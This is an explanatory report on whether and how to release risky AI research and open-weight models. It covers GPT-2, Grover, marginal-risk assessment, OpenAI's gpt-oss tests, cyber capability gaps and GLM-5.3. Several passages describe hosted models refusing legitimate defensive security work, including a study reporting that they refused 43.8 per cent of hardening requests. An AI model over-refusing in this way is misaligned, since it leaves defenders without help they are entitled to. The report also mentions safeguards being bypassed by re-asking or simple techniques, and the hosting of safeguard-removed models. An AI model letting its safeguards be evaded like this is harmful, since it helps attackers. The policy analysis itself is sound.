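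Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI had called its gradual release of the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public. OpenAI's critics drew on the same field. One of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people on both sides had borrowed the customs of computer security without checking whether the reasons for them applied to AI.

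### What attackers gain

The idea of the Goldilocks zone implies that a publication does little to help attackers who would soon have had the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe list three things that affect whether attackers can use a result.

One factor is receptiveness, meaning whether would-be attackers will notice the research and understand it. This depends on the attackers and on how much the researchers explain and where they publish. Another is sufficiency, meaning how much of what an attacker needs is in the research itself. An app that makes fake nudes contains almost everything its user needs, whereas a list of molecules that software predicts to be toxic leaves most of the work undone.

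The third factor is transferability, or how easily attackers can use knowledge meant for defence. A paper on how to detect fake accounts also shows the people who run them what to avoid. Researchers can easily overlook transferability because work meant to protect people doesn't seem to need a misuse review.

### What defenders gain

Defenders also gain little from a paper that tells them what they already know, such as a warning about a technology's one obvious misuse. Learning about one of a system's many hidden weaknesses can be very valuable. Publication helps more if it leads many extra people to work on a solution, and it helps only if a solution is possible. A small change sometimes removes the weakness, but some weaknesses are part of how the system works, and some attacks are too powerful for any defence.

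Someone then has to spread the solution. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. Other solutions require millions of people to act separately, and people update software more readily than they replace locks or change their habits.

The framework doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about publishing. It also covers only security, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what scientists are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a result that harms security more than it helps may still be worth publishing. These other benefits can be large. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that required access to a language model's weights. Under the framework, that research would count as a benefit only where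 it made people safer.

### Software flaws, viruses and master keys

The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws, because a patch removes the flaw completely and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Keeping the flaw secret therefore gives users little protection, while reporting it to the maker and later making it public gets it fixed.

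Research on how to make a dangerous virus is different, because defenders may have no good way to use it. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. The answer can vary by virus, and publication might be justified if scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

Some weaknesses are hard to fix even after they are published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple, fully effective countermeasure except to stop using master keys, which hardly anyone wanted to do because building managers find them useful. Even those who agreed to stop would have had to change their locks by hand. The researcher was following the custom in computer security by publishing, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in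 2026 are also slow to fix, since replacing an encryption method takes years.

### Why AI misuse may be harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often more like locks than software, in that the weaknesses it exposes are hard to patch. AI imitates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life. The fraudster who copied a chief executive's voice relied on people recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful, and no company can remove it with a software update. Code words and return calls help, but each family or firm has to adopt them separately.

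Some researchers suggested warning the public about machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe object that this leaves people with a problem they can't solve, and may make them distrust true information too. Automatic detection also has practical limits. Catching cloned voices on the telephone could mean monitoring everyone's calls, which would be expensive and cause many false alarms.

Publication may also tell the main defenders little they didn't already know. If the misuse would happen on Facebook, for example, the defender is a company with many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to reach the insight on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

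### Grover

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had taken the opposite view. In May 2019, three months after the GPT-2 dispute began, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a model built to write fake news. Grover could write an article from a headline, a date and the name of a news site. Paid readers rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

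The team then trained several models, including Grover itself, to tell Grover's articles from human ones, using about 5,000 examples of Grover's output. Grover was right 92 per cent of the time and the best of the other models 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Zellers and colleagues think Grover did best because of how it generated text. It chose each word only from those to which it assigned a high probability, whereas people occasionally use words to which it would assign a low one. Over a whole article, the absence of such words reveals that a machine wrote it. A detector that assigns different probabilities to words is worse at detecting this absence.

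Zellers and colleagues concluded that "the best defense against Grover turns out to be Grover itself", and that researchers should therefore release generators like it. They also thought secrecy would achieve little, because an adversary could build something similar for about $35,000, including data collection. They first shared the largest version with researchers who asked for it, and made it public several months later.

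Their own results show some weaknesses in this argument. They wrote that Grover worked as a detector even against a much larger generator, but the smallest Grover caught the largest one's articles only 71 per cent of the time. An attacker with more computing power than the defender could therefore get more articles past the detector. An attacker could also run the public detector on their own articles and post only those that passed. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the Grover team tried this filtering and that the remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

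Even 92 per cent accuracy is less useful than it sounds if most news is real. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, only about one in ten of the articles it flags will be machine-written.

### What happened to text detection

Companies have since begun selling detectors of AI text, but the evidence on how well detection works is contradictory. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large collection of human and AI text. The commercial detectors did better, and the best of them, Pangram, made almost no mistakes. It remained largely accurate when a rewriting tool had disguised the AI text.

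Pangram did far worse against a different rewriting tool. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another leading detector, each missed more than 96 per cent of the disguised text. Pangram also flagged 14.9 per cent of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent. Some of those researchers may have used AI, so some of the flags may be correct. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on rewrites by current models, and only one distinguished the rewrites reasonably well from human writing. The four that failed included a detector from the time of GPT-2.

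Zellers and colleagues were right that software could learn to recognise machine-written text. But a detector needs constant retraining as generators and ways of disguising their text improve, so releasing one generator helps defenders only temporarily. Companies that make detectors can also pay to use a model and collect its text, so they may not need its weights. And the Russian group had copied most of the articles on its website from other people, so AI detection would not have caught them.

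### Defenders who needed an open model

Computer security now provides better evidence for openness than text detection does. In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Using their own machines also kept the compromised passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

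Other defenders have the same trouble with hosted models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from an American contest in which students defend computer networks. The models refused requests that contained security terms 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help making a system more secure. They also refused more often when users said they had permission to do the work.

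Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Checking users' identities in advance, as Anthropic now does, might solve much of the problem without releasing any weights. But some defenders won't have applied before they are attacked, and others can't legally send their data to an outside company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it to their own systems, and that open models make them less dependent on a few suppliers.

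In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security researcher Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for wide access. Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before releasing. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation they choose, so Saxe expects better AI to help them less than it helps defenders.

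### Who waits longest

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this argument mathematically. Withholding an AI system delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A spy agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a hospital has to wait. In Commey's illustrative starting case, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no way to get a substitute.

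| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Increase if the developer releases the model now |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

On these figures, release helps defenders more than capable attackers, but it helps opportunists most of all. The decision depends on how much harm opportunists would do with the system and how much protection defenders would get from it. Commey's model doesn't supply those values. It compares four ways of releasing or restricting a system, and each is best under some assumptions. It does show that evidence about spies and evidence about amateurs can support opposite conclusions, so a single verdict on "attackers" would obscure this difference.

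### The evidence against openness

Opportunists can download open models whose safeguards someone else has already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face, which had defended itself with an open model, was therefore also distributing versions that would refuse few of an attacker's requests.

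Britain's AI Security Institute estimated how soon such people get the latest abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When one open model refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar gap for a newer open model.

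Attackers and defenders already use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai could have done that work without releasing the models' weights, so the figure is weak evidence that releasing them helps defenders. The same article reports that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

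Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats the speed of repair as the main limit on defence. An open model avoids the fees of a hosted one, but its users have to pay for computers, engineers and checking. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost a defender more overall. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard against every kind of attack, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI favours attackers in the short term.

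### When a fix helps the attacker

The most direct challenge to the case for disclosure comes from software itself. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the gap between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. They gave fixes just published by the maker of a popular web browser to a widely available open-weight model. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced a working attack before the update reached users, and it succeeded against six recent browser versions.

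In this case, defensive knowledge transferred almost completely to offence. An earlier test helps explain why. In April, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked three leading commercial models and two open ones to find two flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. All five failed unless the testers gave them very revealing hints, and a published fix is that kind of hint. The browser experiment used a newer model, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

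*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) stresses that an attack on a browser still has to reach its victims. Lambert, who favours open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept to this view but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The wave is hard to interpret, because disclosures also rise when defenders find and report more flaws.

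### How far the 2020 conclusion holds

Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion has held up best for misuse that targets people directly. When a fake nude of a girl spreads through her school, the school has no equivalent of a software patch that would stop the image from hurting her, and publishing a better image generator does not help her defend herself.

It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from the release of AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can use the same model and then fix what it finds. But someone who discloses a single flaw can first warn the company that has to fix it and wait for the patch. The developer of a model that finds flaws can't warn everyone who would need to act, because the model works on everyone's software, including programs that nobody maintains any more.

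The comparison with software has also shifted, because disclosing flaws no longer favours defenders as strongly as it did in 2020. Disclosure worked well partly because attackers needed time and skill to turn a fix into an attack, and AI has made that step quick and easy. Software makers could respond by sending out updates before publishing the details of the fixes. Open-source projects would find this hardest, because they usually write their fixes in public.

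## How much does one more release add to what is already available?

The open model that turned browser fixes into working attacks was one of many that anyone could download. If its developer had kept the weights private, an attacker might have managed with the next best model or waited a few weeks for a better one. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and knowledge. To estimate it, an assessor has to choose a baseline, the situation to compare the release with. People who disagree about a release have often chosen different baselines.

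### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security, for estimating the marginal risk of open models. The table shows how they applied the steps to sexual images of real people made without consent.

| Step | What the assessor asks | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
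| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Photo-editing software had long made it possible, and one bot using older AI had produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is too widespread to control |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and people without expertise can then use the result |
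| 5. Ease of defence | How easily could society deal with the added risk? | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but sites can remove those made for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the answer depend on? | People will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models had added considerable risk in this case and that defending against it looked hard. But they thought the added risk was low for software that searches for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could also run the same searches, with better access to their own systems.

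The browser experiment of October 2026 casts doubt on the second conclusion, at least for attacks that start from a published fix. As the sixth step requires, Kapoor and colleagues had written down that this conclusion assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Anyone rereading the assessment now can therefore see which assumptions to check.

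### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to score seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete. On the fourth step, four studies gave no evidence of added risk, two gave some, and one gave clear evidence.

The study of biological risk did not compare the model with what people could already find online. The study of disinformation showed that AI makes text cheaper to produce, but it did not show the cost of distributing that text, which is probably larger. The study of deceptive emails did not examine whether existing filters would catch AI-written ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 analysis of voice cloning got a middling score on this step because it discussed how openness affects misuse but made little direct comparison with closed models.

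The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, was about child sexual abuse imagery. As a baseline, they found that less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open image generators.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, though it isn't enough to show that open models add risk. But asking for evidence of added risk will tend to favour release where evidence is scarce, as it is for biological attacks. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that develop or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

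### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, it estimated how much the release would add to what was already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it did this.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is little help in judging what an adversary could do after removing the refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer, while an altered version outscored human experts.

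OpenAI therefore produced the most harmful versions it could, one for biology and one for computer attacks. It assumed an adversary who had machine learning expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. This adversary would be in tier 4 of Zhang's scheme for both technical sophistication and money. OpenAI described its method only in outline and did not release the altered versions.

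OpenAI compared these versions with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared the versions with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every internal test except one, where it was one point ahead. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. On most internal tests, another open model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

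The version of gpt-oss altered for computer attacks did worse than o3 on every test. No model completed an attack in the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-funded group searching for flaws on its own machines could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live system probably couldn't.

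OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them. Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests into one score, is consistent with that conclusion. gpt-oss scores 140.8, below DeepSeek-R1 at 142.2 and Qwen3 at 145.8, although the margins of error overlap.

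### Weaknesses in the gpt-oss study

One result fits the conclusion poorly. OpenAI had asked biologists to write troubleshooting questions about laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. Both the ordinary and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better on these questions than all three open models it was compared with. Of all the tests, this was the one whose answers were least likely to have been in the models' training data. It also measured help with failed experiments, which a beginner in a laboratory might need most.

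The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users but not people who run gpt-oss on their own hardware. Two models with equal scores can therefore carry different risks. Wallace and colleagues admit that they considered only test scores and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run or alter. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues (2026) conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, although they tested the models' abilities and did not measure harm directly.

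They also list ways they may have underestimated the danger. They had little specialist data, gave the model only basic tools, and used mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. But OpenAI did not alter the three rival models in the same way, which makes the added risk look larger than it was. The same changes would probably have raised those models' scores and narrowed the gap.

### How small steps add up

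Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could make dangerous abilities widely available even if no single release is a clear jump. Suppose each of ten releases is 5 per cent riskier than the one before. The total risk grows by about 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), but each developer, comparing its model with the previous one, sees an increase of only 5 per cent. If they all measured from the same starting point and set a limit of 25 per cent above it, the fifth release would exceed the limit.

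Something similar has happened to the general ability of open models. The scores below are from Epoch AI's index.

| Open model | Released | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
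| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's score falls within the margin of error of the previous model's score, so every developer could have said its model was not clearly better than what was already available. But the margins of error for the first and last models don't overlap. The scores rose by more than 9 points in eleven months, more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't show that danger rose at the same rate.

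A fixed baseline would make it easier to notice what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a slow drip, but companies don't agree on one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. This choice could determine whether a model looks dangerous or harmless. The laboratory trial with beginners used the first baseline, because its comparison group had only the internet, while OpenAI mainly used the second for gpt-oss.

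### Combinations and shared goals

Marginal risk is also hard to assign when two results are dangerous only together. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem. Suppose that an image generator can depict a private individual only after it is fine-tuned with a cheap new method, and that the method is useless without a generator. Whichever is released first adds no risk of this kind, and the second adds all of it. Ovadya and Whittlestone suspect that such combinations are especially hard to manage in machine learning, because a model trained for one purpose often works well for another.

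Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that reviewers consider all the models and methods likely to follow from a paper, not just the weaknesses of the first version. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said propagandists would have no use for it because its text was hard to control. Grover and other later models soon began to remove that limitation.

Sometimes the same ability has both good and harmful uses, so researchers can't hold back only the harmful part. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the conflation problem and give the example of software that can hold a convincing conversation, which could support people or manipulate them on a large scale. The AI that raised more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did could presumably have used the same skill to collect for a fake charity. AI research that succeeds at its ordinary goals will produce such abilities even if no researcher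 works on misuse.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish risky work should disregard two common defenses, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the work adds only a little to earlier research. These claims may be true, as when two students rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. But Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would still consider the chance that attackers will discover the result themselves, because researchers' publication policies can't prevent that.

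Marginal analysis takes other people's releases as given, so it can give a very different answer from asking what rule everyone should follow. Imagine ten laboratories that have all found the same dangerous result, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing it. If one stays silent, there is still an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish, so its silence will probably achieve nothing. But every laboratory can make the same calculation, and if they all publish because of it, the result will certainly come out, even though it would have stayed private if all ten had followed a rule against publishing.

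Both calculations are correct, but one predicts what happens if a single laboratory changes its mind and the other what happens if they all do. The whole-field calculation is a poor guide when much of the field won't follow the rule. If nine laboratories hold back and the tenth publishes, the nine lose the credit and other researchers lose the use of their code and models, but the danger still arises. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, and add that whoever breaks the agreement may gain a competitive edge.

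*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis of company policies, warns that a single defector could also prompt many companies to lower their safeguards at once. Matching a careless rival leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users. Misuse could also increase, because a second careless service would give an adversary somewhere to go when the first one closes their account.

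The whole-field question therefore matters most for developers whose choices others are likely to copy. A leading company that delays a release may persuade its rivals to delay theirs, and one that drops a safeguard may give them an excuse to do the same. A student who rebuilds a two-year-old model has little such influence, so the marginal calculation is probably about right in that case.

### What a delay buys

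Even if others will eventually release something similar, holding back can give defenders more time. One way to estimate how much is to look at how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in computer attacks, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The second comparison is weaker evidence because AISI had only a few such networks. CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

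The estimated lag for general ability is a little shorter. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, and its *Open-weight models* gives four months for the first part of 2026. The estimates show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for computer attacks has fallen since 2025 while Epoch AI's general estimate has risen by a month, and the two organisations use different tests. AISI warns that its results can't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

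A less capable model can still add risk if it is cheaper to use. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, it put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker with a small budget could therefore make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. A comparison of test scores alone, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, would not show this difference.

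The value of a few months depends on what defenders can do with them. Four months is usually long enough to patch a program, but not to replace an encryption method.

Delay also has some value even if defenders don't use the time to prepare. If an ability would cause $10 million of harm a month once it was openly available, a five-month delay would avoid $50 million of harm. If defenders used those months to halve the later damage, they would save a further $60 million a year. But the delay would also hold back five months of the release's benefits, which could be worth more than the harm avoided.

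These lags show what the leading closed developers gain by keeping their weights private. A developer of open models usually gains less by withholding a model, because its rivals' models are closer to its own. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart and scored less than 2 points apart, so withholding either one would have made little difference to what people could download that spring. But if every developer of open models had waited an extra six months while closed models advanced as before, the lag in computer attacks would have been 10 to 13 months instead of four to seven.

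## Which form of release suits which path to harm?

A developer who wants to be careful with a model could hold it back for six months, publish the paper without the code, offer the model as a service or share the weights with a few laboratories. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed such options in 2019 because they thought arguing over whether to release research at all was dividing researchers into two camps. Their list has three dimensions: content, timing and distribution.

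The content of a release is what the researchers make available. A finished program that anyone can run helps an adversary most. Researchers can instead release source code, training data, a trained model or only a paper. They can also decide how much detail the paper contains and whether it mentions their ideas about harmful uses. Some options fall in between, such as synthetic media software whose makers published the code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use.

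Researchers can release everything at once, after a fixed delay, or in stages that start with a weaker version. They can also wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same thing, or review the decision every couple of months. They can give access to the general public, or only to people whose requests they approve case by case, organisations that have passed an audit, or a circle of researchers who already trust each other.

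Researchers can release each part of a project differently. The students who built PIGEON, a model that works out where a photograph was taken, published their method but withheld the trained model.

### Matching the release to the path

An assessor who has traced a path to harm can look for the obstacle that now stops most adversaries, then choose a form of release that leaves it in place.

| Feature of the path | Release that fits | What supports the link |
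|---|---|---|
| Most would-be adversaries lack skill | Publish the paper, but hold back the app, the weights or easy-to-run code | Evidence that fake nudes spread once the tools became easy; only argument that holding tools back would have slowed this |
| Adversaries haven't thought of the misuse | Leave harmful uses out of the paper and tell defenders privately | Argument |
| A few organisations can repair the weakness quickly | Tell them first and publish once the repair is ready | Evidence from software patches |
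| The repair will take years | Announce the danger but keep the method secret | Argument; the cryptography findings are too recent to judge |
| Nobody can repair the weakness | Withhold the dangerous part, or share it only for a specific, checked project | Argument |
| Misuse would show up quickly | Offer a service first, in stages, and watch how people use it | Some evidence, since companies have caught misuse of their own services |
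| Defenders lack a tool that attackers can get | Release it widely, or give defenders early access | Some evidence, from Hugging Face's use of an open model and from Project Glasswing |

There is little evidence on which form of release works best, because each result is first released only once. Researchers who withhold a tool and then see no misuse can't tell whether withholding it is the reason. There is more evidence on software flaws, because security researchers have disclosed many thousands of them in different ways.

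Several rows can apply to the same result and favour opposite choices. For example, keeping the weights of a model that finds software flaws private could stop unskilled criminals from using it, but could also stop a hospital that can't legally send its data to an outside company. Withholding an easy tool also stops unskilled people only until somebody else builds one, and AI agents that turn papers into working software will make that happen sooner.

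### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released a paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

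OpenAI used the months in between to look for misuse. It watched online forums and shared the larger versions early with research groups at four universities. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible people found the text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The other two groups, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, worked on bias and on detecting the model's output.

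By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Cornell's readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so the last stage seemed to add little. That comparison was probably the most useful result of the staged release, because it measured what the next release would change. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was harder to interpret, since it could have meant that the delay was working, that nobody wanted the model, or that the people misusing it didn't discuss it on forums.

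The delay also could work only if nobody else built the model. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. For about ten weeks before OpenAI's final release, an adversary who wanted a model of that size could download theirs.

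Critics said OpenAI was seeking publicity and that outside researchers couldn't check its claims. Ovadya and Whittlestone took both objections seriously, warning that restricting research can concentrate power in a few groups and frighten the public by making an advance look more dangerous than it is. The news coverage of a model supposedly too dangerous to release was also an attention hazard, because it showed propagandists what to look for.

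With hindsight, OpenAI was slowing down the production of text, which wasn't the main obstacle. Most influence operations since then have had plenty of text and few readers. Releasing a model in stages of increasing size makes sense if a larger version might suddenly make an attack possible and the developer would notice in time to cancel the next stage. OpenAI could have cancelled a later stage of GPT-2 but could not have taken back a version it had already released. It offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, only through its own service, where it could monitor users and close accounts.

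### GLM-5.3 and its security partners

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai spread the release of GLM-5.3 over two weeks. The model was a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face's staff had used to investigate the break-in to their systems. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company had expected. On one test of attacks against software, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent.

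Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights. It planned about two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that Z.ai would also use the time to strengthen the model's security. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights went online on 28 August.

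Besides security partners, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service also had early access to the model, from around the time of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE. On 19 August, Z.ai let outside developers connect their own software to it, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The two-week restriction therefore applied to the weights, not to the model's abilities. Restricting only the weights could still be sensible, because Z.ai can refuse requests and close accounts on its own service.

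In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai later published a joint framework on open models, so the researcher may not have been a neutral observer. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

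OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with advanced cyber skills would speed up attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in tests at Anthropic. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated it the most capable open-weight model for computer attacks.

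Some evidence points the other way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the American and British institutes jointly tested another open model, Kimi K3. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. But in Z.ai's own comparison on the same set of tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, so Kimi K3's reassuring result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

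Two weeks is enough to find and fix some faults in a model's safeguards, but it is little time to repair the world's software. Barry found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, so the extra two weeks lengthened that head start by about 7 per cent. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped people who can't retrain a model or find a version that someone else has altered.

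Such people would also have trouble running the model, since Cornelißen puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One person can download a model many times, so there were probably far fewer users than downloads. Even so, Z.ai could no longer have withdrawn the model if its partners had found something alarming in September.

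### The DNA-screening study

Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, the journal Science published a Microsoft-led study that found gaps in this screening. The researchers kept their findings confidential at first and worked with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations, much as a computer-security team handles a newly discovered flaw. Several of the software makers improved their products before the paper came out.

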